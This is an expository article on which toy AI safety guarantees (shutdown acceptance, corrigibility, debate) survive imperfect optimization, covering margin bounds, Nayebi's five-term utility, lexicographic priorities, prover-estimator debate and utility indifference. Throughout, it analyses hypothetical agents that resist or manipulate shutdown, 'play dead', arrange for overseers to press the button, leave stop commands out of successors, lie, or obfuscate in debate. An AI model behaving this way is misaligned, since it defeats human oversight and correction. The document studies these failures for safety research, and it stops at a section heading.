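# Knife-edge and approximation-robust safety guarantees: which toy results survive imperfect optimization

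## What a toy safety guarantee assumes, and how real systems depart from it

A toy safety guarantee is a theorem that a simplified artificial agent, in a simplified setting, has some safety property, such as accepting shutdown or leaving a decision to a person. Most of these theorems assume that the agent always picks the best available action. Real systems only approximate such an agent, because they search for a limited time, work from incomplete information and learn their objectives from examples. Some guarantees weaken gradually as the resulting errors grow, while others fail completely if there is any error at all.

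A choice between two actions is enough to show a complete failure. Suppose a delivery robot can either leave the power switch on its back exposed or cover it. Its designers have made both actions worth exactly 10 units to the robot and added a rule that ties go to leaving the switch exposed. If the robot calculates perfectly, it never covers the switch. But if an error of one part in ten billion makes covering come out at 10.000000001, the tie rule no longer applies, and the robot covers the switch every time. If covering were worth only 9, the same error would not change the robot's choice.

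### The basic terms

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. A policy specifies an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every situation the agent could meet. Since actions often have uncertain results, the theory scores a policy by its expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A policy with a 90% chance of utility 10 and a 10% chance of utility 0 has an expected utility of 9. The probabilities come from the agent's world model, its account of how actions and events lead to outcomes.

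Regret is how much expected utility a policy loses compared with the best available policy. If the best policy earns 10 and the robot's policy earns 9.7, the regret is 0.3. A policy is epsilon-optimal when its regret is at most epsilon (ε), so this one is 0.5-optimal but not 0.1-optimal. Regret is measured by the theorem's utility function, which may not reflect the harm at all. For example, the robot that covers its switch has zero regret because both actions are worth 10.

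*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the standard way to add up an agent's rewards over many steps, in which each step counts for γ times as much as the one before it. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If the reward at every step is between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight when γ = 0.99 and about 0.003% when γ = 0.9.

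### The shutdown problem

Much of the theory concerns how to make an agent accept being shut down, which *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) posed as a small case of the problem of making agents corrigible. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to alter it or turn it off. A shutdown button is a crude form of correction, but almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to stop people from pressing it, since a running agent can achieve more than a stopped one. Designers could reward the agent for shutting down, but they would have to set the size of the reward carefully. If the reward is too low, the agent still gains by stopping people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the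 agent gains by getting them to press it.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent in the model has three actions that differ only in the probability that the button is pressed, for example 0.3 for Leave, 0.1 for Prevent and 0.9 for Cause. A safe agent chooses Leave. If the agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed, all three actions are equally good to it, which is also the delivery robot's situation. Thornley notes that when an agent is indifferent between two equally good options, even a slight improvement to one makes the agent strictly prefer it.

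Researchers differ on which shutdown property an agent should have. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. The choice also affects robustness, because an agent allowed to favour shutdown can err in that direction, whereas any error violates a requirement to favour neither outcome.

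### The usual form of a guarantee

Most toy guarantees have the form "if the agent exactly maximizes utility function U under world model M, then property P holds." In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Each time, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. The research problem is to find a U that guarantees good behaviour around the button, which is P in this model. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) builds U as a weighted sum of five parts, giving the most weight to deference to a human and the least to ordinary usefulness. Nayebi proves that "every optimal assistant policy" waits for the human's decision whenever waiting is possible.

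Researchers have several reasons for starting with agents that nobody could build. Soares and colleagues do not expect to attach literal buttons to real agents with these methods; they want a model small enough to reason about. Thornley uses theorems to guide design, since an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions, and a designer can go through the conditions one by one. The AI Alignment Forum page *unbounded analysis* compares this approach to chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by searching every legal continuation, which no computer could do. It took several further insights before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 47 years later, but a programmer who could not describe a solution even with unlimited computing power would not have understood the problem. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022)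 concedes that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but adds that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, aims to bring them closer to optimal.

The chess argument supports impossibility results better than safety guarantees. If an unlimited agent cannot do a task, neither can a limited one, but a limited agent may be unsafe even when an unlimited one is safe. Researchers still disagree about how much we can learn about real systems from exact models.

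### Three ways to depart from it

An agent with the right objective and the right world model may still choose badly because it runs out of time to search or picks its actions partly at random. Regret is the natural measure of this kind of error. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) think near-optimal policies may be attainable in constrained settings such as chess but are extremely unlikely for real-world goals. They also point out that a language model, which produces text by sampling one fragment at a time, gives every possible output at least a minute probability. A property of the form "the agent never does X" is then false of every such model, so P has to become a statement about how probable X is.

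In the second case the agent chooses perfectly according to its objective and world model, but one or both are wrong. Their departure from the correct ones is the agent's model error. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied agents that follow shutdown instructions because the instructions carry information about what people value, and found scenarios in which mistakes in the programmed reward function remove that incentive. Wrong world models are even harder to avoid. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that a real agent is part of its world and smaller than it, so the hypotheses it can consider do not include the true world.

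A uniform bound on the model's error, meaning a limit that holds in every situation, also limits the agent's regret. Suppose the agent's estimate of every plan is within 0.1 of the truth. The best plan is worth 10 but looks worth 9.9, while another is worth 9.85 but looks worth 9.95. The agent takes the worse plan and loses 0.15. It can lose at most 0.2, since its estimates of the two plans can each be off by at most 0.1. Tětek and colleagues prove more generally that if the estimates are always within ε of the truth, perfectly maximizing them gives a true value within 2ε of the best possible.

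Machine learning rarely supplies such a bound. A trained network approximates an objective or a world model, and its developers know the error only on the data they sampled. Suppose a network predicts how people would rate a situation, with an average error of 0.01 over 10,000 test situations. It could be off by 0.01 on all of them, or right on 9,999 and off by 100 on one. If that one error makes the situation look good, an agent that searches for highly rated situations will head for it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a railway junction with four possible switch settings, where the agent's values match the human ones on three settings but the agent rates the fourth, a collision, highest. Benchmarks may also omit features of real use such as tools, users, permissions and incentives, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*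 (2026) notes.

Besides the exact theorem, Nayebi proves an approximate one for a single decision. It has one term for the agent's regret and another for the largest difference between the learned and true utility over all possible histories, so it covers both poor choices and errors in the learned utility. The theorem assumes a uniform bound on that difference, though, and Nayebi leaves data coverage and generalization as the remaining challenge.

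### Knife-edge and approximation-robust guarantees

Comparing guarantees requires a measure of error and a measure of failure, such as the probability that property P does not hold. Let F(ε) be the worst failure among all agents whose error is at most ε. The toy guarantee is then F(0) = 0, where a zero-error agent also follows any tie-breaking rule the theorem specifies.

- The guarantee is approximation-robust if F(ε) goes to zero as ε goes to zero, at a rate that someone can state.
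- It is a knife-edge guarantee if there is some fixed amount of failure c, greater than zero, such that F(ε) is at least c for every ε above zero, however small.

A larger ε only adds agents to the set, so F(ε) never falls as ε grows. As ε approaches zero, F(ε) therefore either approaches zero too or stays above some positive value.

For the delivery robot, the error ε is the largest mistake in the estimated value of either action. When both actions are worth 10, F(ε) is 1 for every ε above zero, which is the worst kind of knife-edge. When covering the switch is worth 9, F(ε) is 0 for every ε below 0.5, because two opposite mistakes of that size are too small to close the gap between the two values. This gap, called the margin and written Δ (Delta), makes the second robot's safety robust.

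Gunter and colleagues use a definition of this type, calling an environment safe only if every epsilon-optimal policy reaches a designated shutdown state within N steps on average. They show that safety in this sense can have a knife-edge in the world model. Their example changes a safe environment so that every path that led to shutdown leads instead to a look-alike state, where the agent can collect a tiny reward δ at each step and, with probability δ per step, become active again. With δ = 0.001, it stays dormant for 1,000 steps on average and then resumes. As δ shrinks, the new environment approaches the old one in both rewards and transitions, yet the nearly optimal policies never reach real shutdown. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead". Requiring that no other state be too close to shutdown restores the guarantee. The bound on the time to shutdown then stays as close to N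 as one likes, provided the change to the environment is small enough.

An earlier, informal version of the distinction appears in *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018). Garrabrant asked that a proposal for safe AI not depend on the system being sufficiently powerful, or at least fail gracefully when the system is weaker than planned. A commenter, adamShimi, reduced this to whether the proposal works only in the limit of optimality.

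Tětek and colleagues judge by the worst agent because this shows whether a formal guarantee is possible. Real errors are not chosen by an adversary, and they accept that worst-case analysis may be too pessimistic and that their results do not imply that every such agent will do badly. A knife-edge result therefore means that the theorem gives no protection and any safety must come from somewhere else, not that the system will fail. In the robot's case, a less pessimistic analysis would hardly help. If the errors in the two estimates are random and equally likely to favour either action, the robot covers its switch half the time.

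### Four questions for any result

1. Does failure vanish as error vanishes? This separates robust guarantees from knife-edge ones, and the answer can differ by type of error. A guarantee may tolerate poor choices and still break under the slightest change to the world model.

2. How fast does it vanish? At an error of 0.0001, a failure bound equal to the error is 0.0001, one equal to its square root is 0.01, and one that shrinks like 1/ln(1/ε) is still about 0.11. Constants matter as much. Nayebi bounds the probability of failure by a constant C times the combined error, and C grows as the utility gaps between safe and unsafe behaviour narrow. If C were 300, keeping failure below 1% would take a combined error below about 0.00003. Gunter and colleagues likewise warn that the changes their theorem tolerates may be impractically small.

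3. In what measure must the error be small? A uniform bound is worth far more than an average over test data, and regret has the same ambiguity. Adapting an example from Tětek and colleagues, let the discount factor be 0.99 and let a policy behave perfectly except after one observation, which has a probability of 0.001. After that observation it earns nothing ever again and so loses 99 of a possible 100 units. Its regret at the outset is only 0.099. The policy is 0.1-optimal from the start and disastrous in the situation where it matters, so a theorem that needs small regret in every situation does not cover it.

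4. How does the bound change with the number of decisions? If each decision independently carries a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over 100 decisions and 63% over 1,000. Failures need not be independent, and an early mistake can make later ones more likely or put the agent beyond correction. A guarantee for a single decision therefore leaves open what happens to a system that makes thousands of them.

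## Why a margin between safe and unsafe actions tolerates error

When a tiny error breaks the tie and leads the delivery robot to cover its switch, the robot loses no utility. A small error can completely change which action an agent takes while barely changing the utility it can get, and safety properties are about the action.

### Why values are stable and choices are not

Suppose the best option has an estimated utility of 10, and an error then changes the estimate for every option by at most ε. The original best option still looks worth at least 10 − ε, and no option looks worth more than 10 + ε. The highest estimated utility therefore changes by at most ε, however many options there are.

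A similar result holds when rewards arrive over many steps. If the reward at each step changes by at most ε, the value of any action, assuming the best possible play afterwards, changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) restates this standard result. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the value changes by at most 0.1, on a scale where totals can reach 100.

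Claude Berge's 1959 maximum theorem covers the general case. It assumes that utility depends continuously on the action and on some adjustable quantity, such as the reward function, and that the available actions form a compact set (any finite list qualifies) that doesn't change abruptly. Then the best attainable value changes continuously as the adjustable quantity changes. The set of best actions is less stable. A tiny change in the reward function can't introduce a new best action far from all the old ones, but it can remove actions that used to tie for best. In the robot's case, the set contains both "leave" and "cover" at the tie, but only "cover" after the error.

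Xu shows that a small change in reward can abruptly change the optimal policy wherever finitely many actions tie. To prove this, Xu adds ε to the value of one tied action and finds a reward function that produces the new values. This function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, but it makes that action the only optimal one. Choosing evenly at random among the tied actions doesn't help much. With m tied actions, the same change moves (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is half for two actions and 90% for ten. Xu uses the result to explain sudden changes in the behaviour of language models trained by reward, where many answers earn almost the same score. The proof concerns exactly optimal policies, so it shows that such jumps are possible in training but not how common they are.

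When the best action's value exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, a small enough change in the rewards can't change the agent's choice. If the reward at each step changes by at most ε, the inequality for values limits the change in each action's value to ε/(1 − γ). The best action therefore stays best while ε is below Δ(1 − γ)/2. For Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.005 per step.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this difference the action gap. As *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains, a wrong choice hurts performance more when the gap is larger, but is also less likely. Near-ties are therefore a fairly minor concern for performance, but not for safety, because two actions can have the same utility even when one of them disables the off switch. Exact ties can cause problems for performance too. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio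 Realizability* (2022) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, and gives a counterexample to a learning guarantee that relies heavily on a tie between two actions. Assuming a positive gap restores the guarantee, because it limits how often the learned policy departs from the optimal one.

### The margin bound

The same reasoning gives a bound on the probability of an unsafe choice. Let U be the true utility and Û the learned utility that the agent uses. The bound needs three assumptions:

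- For every possible outcome, Û and U differ by at most ε_model.
- The agent's policy has regret of at most ε_ctrl, measured by Û.
- Every unsafe choice costs at least Δ in true utility. In other words, if someone replaced the unsafe choices with safe ones and left the rest of the policy alone, expected U would rise by at least Δ times the probability of an unsafe choice.

Call that probability p, and call the policy with the replacements the repaired policy. The proof takes three steps.

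1. By the third assumption, the repair gains at least pΔ in true utility.

2. Switching from U to Û changes the expected utility of each policy by at most ε_model. The repair therefore gains at least pΔ − 2ε_model in learned utility.

3. The agent's policy is within ε_ctrl of the best available by Û, so no change to it can gain more than ε_ctrl.

Hence pΔ − 2ε_model ≤ ε_ctrl, or

p ≤ (ε_ctrl + 2ε_model)/Δ.

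With Δ = 1, ε_ctrl = 0.01 and ε_model = 0.02, the probability of an unsafe choice is at most 5%. The guarantee is approximation-robust because this bound shrinks in proportion to the error, with a constant of 1/Δ, so halving both errors halves the bound.

Step 3 works only if the repaired policy is one the agent could have had. If developers measure regret against the best policy that a small network can represent, and no small network makes the safe choice everywhere, low regret implies nothing about safety.

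Step 2 is wasteful. The two policies behave identically except where the agent would have chosen unsafely, so errors in Û elsewhere cancel out. Counting only the part that differs, the repair gains at least p(Δ − 2ε_model) by Û, and so

p ≤ ε_ctrl/(Δ − 2ε_model)

as long as 2ε_model is less than Δ. In the example this lowers the bound from 5% to about 1%. Model error uses up part of the margin, and what remains has to absorb the agent's poor choices. An agent that chooses perfectly by Û never fails until ε_model reaches half the margin, which is why the delivery robot with a margin of 1 tolerates any error below 0.5.

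At Δ = 0, the first form of the bound reduces to 0 ≤ ε_ctrl + 2ε_model, which is true for any p, so the agent could choose unsafely every time without violating it. A positive margin can also be too small to help. If the errors add up to 0.05 and Δ is 0.02, the formula limits the probability to 2.5, but a probability is never more than 1 anyway. Multiplying the whole utility function by 100 doesn't help, because the errors grow by the same factor as the margin.

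The bound also allows rare disasters. If the learned utility is perfect and each unsafe choice reduces utility by exactly Δ, an agent that chooses unsafely with probability ε_ctrl/Δ has a regret of exactly ε_ctrl, so these assumptions cannot give a better bound. With Δ = 1 and a regret of 0.001, the agent makes one unsafe choice per thousand decisions, or about a thousand a day if it makes a million decisions a day. Designers could lower the bound to one in a million by raising the penalty for a disaster from 1 unit to 1,000, but only if regret stayed at 0.001 on a utility scale of thousands.

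### Nayebi's single-step theorem

The margins in Nayebi's theorem on corrigibility are set by hand. The theorem concerns a one-round game in which the assistant and a human each see part of the situation. The assistant sends a message and makes one of three moves. It can carry out its task without asking, shut itself off, or wait for the human to allow the task or switch the assistant off. The assistant's utility is a weighted sum of five terms.

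| Term | What it scores | Values | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | Waiting for the human | +1 for waiting, −1 for either other move | 16 |
| U₂, switch access | Change in the expected chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 9 |
| U₃, truthfulness | The truth of everything in the message | +1 if all true, −1 otherwise | 8 |
| U₄, caution | Average change in how well a set of side goals could still be met | −1 to 0 | 4 |
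| U₅, usefulness | Value of the task | −B to B | 1 |

Nayebi requires the weights α₁ to α₅ to decrease and to satisfy three further inequalities, called the weight gaps. The gaps ensure that no combination of gains on the other terms can outweigh a failure of deference, truthfulness or caution. The example weights, with B = 1, illustrate this.

An assistant that defers by waiting scores at least 16 − 8 − 4 − 1 = 3, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and gets the worst task result. One that doesn't wait scores at most −16 + 8 + 1 = −7. Waiting is therefore better by at least 10, which is the first margin, Δ₁. In general, Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅.

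If an assistant waits, its total is at least 16 + 8 − 4 − 1 = 19 when it is truthful and at most 16 − 8 + 1 = 9 when it lies. The second margin, Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, is therefore also 10.

The third margin compares truthful messages that differ in impact. Nayebi writes c_min for the caution score of an avoidable impact. If c_min = −1, the worst total without such an impact is 16 + 8 − 1 = 23, and the best total with one is 16 + 8 − 4 + 1 = 21. The margin is then Δ₃ = −c_min·α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 2.

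Waiting always leaves the switch usable in this game, so switch access (U₂) needs no separate margin, and its weight appears in none of the formulas.

For the approximate theorem, Nayebi bounds the probability of each failure by the combined error divided by its margin and adds the three results:

probability of failure ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃.

Here C = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7, mostly because the third margin is narrow. To keep the bound on failure at or below 1%, the combined error must be at most 0.01/0.7, or about 0.014.

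The five terms can add up to anything from −38 to 25, so the permitted combined error of 0.014 is only about one part in 4,400 of the range. If all of it is model error, ε_model can be at most 0.0036, or one part in 17,600. An error in the learned deference score is multiplied by 16 in the total, so even if everything else were perfect, that score would have to be within about 0.0002 of the correct +1 or −1 in every possible history. Cutting the weight on usefulness from 1 to 0.1 raises the permitted combined error only to 0.023.

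Part of this strictness comes from the proof. Nayebi measures ε_ctrl by the true utility, so step 1 of the margin argument gives pΔ ≤ ε_ctrl, with no term for model error. A wrong learned utility can do damage only by leading to a worse policy, and true regret includes all of that damage. Nayebi's proof converts the gain into learned utility and back, adding 2ε_model each way, so the theorem is correct but looser than necessary. Training lowers regret measured by the learned utility Û, and developers can rarely observe the true utility, so the version that measures ε_ctrl by Û and has a 2ε_model term is more useful. It would allow a model error of 0.0071 in the example.

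The theorem is also more demanding than the example suggests. Nayebi describes c_min as the smallest negative value the caution term can take. The proof needs this to mean the negative value nearest zero, because the slightest impact carries the smallest penalty. Setting c_min = −1 therefore assumes that impact is all or nothing. If an impact could score −0.01, a caution weight of 4 would give it a penalty of only 0.04. That impact might add 2 units of usefulness, so the margin would disappear. Restoring a margin of 2 requires a caution weight of 400, and the weights above it must rise too. Weights of 607, 402, 401, 400 and 1 would work, but they reduce the permitted error to about one part in 170,000 of the range.

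For language models, Nayebi proposes measuring deference by the log-probability of a stop token and caution by distances between the model's internal representations. Both vary continuously, whereas the proof relies on a jump from −1 to +1. A distance can be arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no third margin unless designers decide to ignore small impacts. In the abstract, Nayebi also describes each term as learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a uniform bound.

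A second part of the theorem concerns usefulness. Let g be the average usefulness when no failure occurs, and assume that it is not negative because the human switches the assistant off whenever the task looks worse than stopping. Then expected usefulness is at least g − (B + g)C times the combined error. If g = 0.5, the assistant does more good than harm on average up to a combined error of 0.48, over thirty times what the 1% failure bound allows. At that level, however, the theorem allows it to lie, act without approval or cause an avoidable impact a third of the time. (Nayebi's multi-step version of the theorem has further constants, which grow with the number of steps.)

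### Strict priorities and noisy scores

Nayebi calls the five-term utility lexicographic. An agent with truly lexicographic preferences would compare its options on deference and consider truthfulness only to break ties. The theorem instead uses a weighted sum, without which it would not hold under approximate optimization.

Suppose the assistant is waiting for the human and has ten possible messages, all equally deferential, of which one is truthful. With exact scores, all ten tie on deference, so the assistant chooses the truthful one. Learned scores hardly ever tie exactly. One message might get 1.0000001 for deference and another 0.9999998, and under a strict priority order the assistant would choose the higher-scoring one without considering truthfulness. If the noise is unrelated to truthfulness, the assistant lies 90% of the time. Making the noise a thousand times smaller doesn't help,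 since any difference breaks the tie, so the guarantee is knife-edge for every term below the first. In the weighted sum, the noise changes the total by only a few millionths of a unit while telling the truth adds 16, so the assistant still tells the truth.

Uncertainty about the future has the same effect even when the agent has learned everything well. If its top priority is to maximize the probability that the off switch will still work tomorrow, it will almost never find two plans with exactly the same probability. It will therefore choose the plan with the higher probability, even if the difference is only in the tenth decimal place.

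The usual repair is to treat nearly equal scores as tied. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a tolerance τ. Their algorithm keeps every action whose first score is within τ of the best, then keeps those within τ of the best remaining second score, and so on. They prove that it learns a policy that respects the priority order if, among other conditions, τ is greater than zero and smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of different actions. (As written, the condition covers all pairs of actions, so a single exact tie would make it impossible to meet. It makes sense only for pairs whose values differ.)

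If each learned score is within ε of the true one, two tied actions can appear up to 2ε apart, so τ, the tolerance for treating actions as tied, must be at least 2ε. An action that is truly worse by a gap G may appear only G − 2ε worse, so τ must also be less than G − 2ε. Both conditions can hold only if ε is less than a quarter of G. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that designers can't generally know the gap in advance. Shrinking τ towards zero during training doesn't safely avoid this problem, because if τ shrinks faster than the learned scores settle, the algorithm may keep discarding actions that are truly tied for best.

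A weaker guarantee holds for a tolerance τ of any size. In the long run, the first and second objectives each fall short of their proper values by at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1. Without further assumptions, no such bound holds for the third objective or those below it. An action that the tolerance allows on the first two objectives can have any value on the third, which is truthfulness in Nayebi's order.

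Unlike a strict order, a weighted sum cannot put deference ahead of a task reward that has no upper limit, because no finite weight is large enough. Designers who use weights therefore have to cap the task reward and choose weights to match the cap.

### Stable arguments in prover-estimator debate

Nayebi's margins come from the agent's utility function. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the margin is a property of the question and of the argument for its answer. Debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems argue, one of them breaks the question into smaller claims, and a human judges only a final claim that is simple enough to assess.

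A dishonest debater can defeat the basic version by obfuscation, which means splitting an easy question into claims that nobody can check. For example, to argue that a large composite number is prime, the debater splits the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Fast tests show that the number is composite, so both sides know at least one claim is false, but finding which one may be computationally infeasible.

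In the new protocol, one system, the prover, splits the question into q subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability distribution over which of them are true. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and bets on whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. After d rounds of splitting, a human judges the final claim. If obfuscation hides one false subclaim among the q so that neither system can find it, the estimator can give each a 1/q chance of being false, which leaves the prover no large error to bet against.

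This defence can also defeat honest provers. An estimator can start with a badly wrong probability for the main claim and support it by being slightly wrong about each of many subclaims, so that the prover never finds a large error among them. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the argument is stable. An argument with q subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero, randomly corrupting the true answers to the subclaims so that each is wrong with probability at most ε makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every pattern of corruption and at every point the debate might reach.

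Any argument is stable with ρ = q, because the conclusion can change only if some answer does. No smaller ρ works for a chain of reasoning in which every step must hold. If a proof has 100 steps and each is wrong 1% of the time, the errors could be spread out so that exactly one step is wrong every time, and the conclusion would always fail.

A majority vote does much better. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority means reversing a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4, exactly a quarter of them could be wrong every time, which would always overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. In general, if a share s of the studies is favourable, ρ is s/(s − 1/2), which rises to 51 when 51% are favourable. The lead over one half plays the same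 role as Δ in the margin bound, and the protection disappears as it goes to zero.

The main theorem has two parts, and only one of them needs stability.

- Completeness: if a prover knows the answer to every subclaim and the argument is ρ-stable, an honest prover can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator. If each condition holds on all but a fraction of the questions, the result holds on all but twice that fraction.
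- Soundness: for any prover there is an estimator, needing a limited number of queries to the prover's own strategy, that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most the fraction of correct answers divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η.

If an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true answer. This makes the protocol less useful but does not help a dishonest prover.

The theorem tolerates imperfect training, but the tolerance shrinks quickly as the number of rounds grows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if the two systems are within ε/ρ^(d+1) of an equilibrium, in which neither can do much better, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4, three rounds and a target of 95% correct answers, they must be within about 0.00004 of equilibrium, and the conditions on knowledge and stability may each fail on at most 0.004%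 of questions. The computation the estimator needs also grows like 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. Ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion, so the estimator could not handle a vote over hundreds of studies in one step.

The definition of stability is easy to get wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras based their first version on conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's separate probability of error.

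How much the assumption excludes is an open question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments, and they suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to machine-checked proofs. Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, was less convinced. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol, she praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions down.

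Training may not reach the equilibrium. In controlled experiments with prover-estimator games, Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found that the systems settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or on equilibria in which the debate conveyed no information. An error tolerance of 0.00004 does not help if gradient-based training leads the systems to outcomes like these.

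## Making an agent exactly indifferent to shutdown

Utility indifference adds a compensating term to the agent's utility so that shutting down is worth exactly as much as carrying on. The agent then has no reason to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. This method deliberately leaves no gap in utility between the two outcomes, whereas a margin protects safety by making the safe action clearly better than the unsafe ones.

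### The compensating term

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI system whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person ready to detonate explosives if the system turns against people. The explosives alone provide little protection, because the system can plan to seize the detonator first. If the system valued being blown up as much as succeeding, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plan.

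Armstrong ties the explosion to a chance event such as a quantum measurement. Outcome 1 almost certainly sets off the explosives and outcome 0 does not. Among possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement, let U₁ and U₀ be the average utilities of those with outcomes 1 and 0. The new utility function adds U₀ − U₁ to every world with outcome 1, which raises or lowers their average to U₀. For example, if the worlds with outcome 1 averaged 2 and those with outcome 0 average 50, each world with outcome 1 gains 48. The correction works on whatever utility function the system already has, so the designers don't need to know what the system values or what would count as turning against people. The calculation fails if the system becomes certain that outcome 0 can't happen, because U₀ is then an average over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero.

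Soares and colleagues applied the idea to a button whose chance of being pressed depends on what the agent does. They start with a normal utility function, U_N, and another, U_S, that rewards safe shutdown. For each first action a, let

- p(a) be the probability that someone presses the button,
- v_N(a) be the expected value of U_N if nobody does, and
- v_S(a) be the expected value of U_S if somebody does.

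The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where the compensating term is f(a) = v_N(a) − v_S(a). Its expected utility for action a is then

(1 − p(a))·v_N(a) + p(a)·(v_S(a) + v_N(a) − v_S(a)) = v_N(a).

The agent's expected utility no longer depends on the probability of a press. If the delivery robot expects 10 units from working and 1 from shutting down, the compensation is 9 and both outcomes are worth 10, so it gains nothing by lowering the chance of a press from 0.3 to 0.1.

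### What the construction achieves and where it fails

Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down properly once someone has pressed the button, because by then the compensation is a fixed amount that can't affect its next choice. They also proved that it won't give up any normal utility to change the probability of a press. Until it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts like an ordinary U_N agent that is certain nobody will.

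That certainty causes the failures they found. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, and leaving out the command that stops the machines would save 0.01 units of effort. If someone later presses the button, the runaway machines will do 1,000 units of damage, as measured by U_S. The agent leaves the command out, because v_S does not appear in its expected utility. The compensation rises by 1,000.01 to cover both the damage and the saving. The same holds for any saving above zero and any amount of damage, so the agent has no reason to keep its successors or subsystems responsive to the button.

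The other failure, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news, is that the agent arranges for the button to be pressed after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss yields 10 units on heads and nothing on tails, so an agent that just watches expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. That raises v_N to 10, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button could commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointment, so that people press it. It would also have a reason to change people who tend to shut it down after what it regards as good news.

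They thought that calculating the compensation with counterfactuals instead of conditional probabilities might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem seemed harder to them, because the method works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown.

### What a small error costs

The theorem assumes exact compensation. If the compensation term is too large by d, the expected utility of action a becomes v_N(a) + d·p(a), and the probability of a press matters again. The agent will then give up some v_N to make a press more likely if d is positive, or less likely if d is negative. The most it will give up is |d| times the change in probability, which is never more than |d|.

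Suppose again that the chance of a press is 0.3 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. If d = −0.01, trying to prevent a press gains the agent 0.002 units. If prevention carries no penalty, even this small gain makes the agent choose it every time. The guarantee is therefore knife-edge in the compensating term when manipulation carries no penalty, because any error raises the probability of failure from 0 to 1.

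There is some margin for error if manipulation lowers the agent's utility. If either kind lowers it by 0.1 units, for example, the agent leaves the button alone as long as d is between −0.5 and about 0.17. For a simpler scheme with a fixed reward for shutdown, Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that a reward close to the right value may be enough when manipulation greatly lowers the agent's utility, but that it has to be closer as this loss shrinks. The margin depends on the agent's circumstances, so the designers don't control it, and a more capable agent will probably find methods with a smaller loss.

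The size of d depends on how the designers calculate the compensation, because d is the mismatch between the forecast used to set the compensation and the one the agent uses to choose. A 1% error on a total of 10,000 units adds a mismatch of 100 if only one forecast contains it, but cancels out if both do. Designers can therefore keep d small by using a single forecast for both purposes, provided they update it constantly. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. Continuing is now worth much more to the agent, so it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown unless the compensation rises at once.

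### Carey's two games

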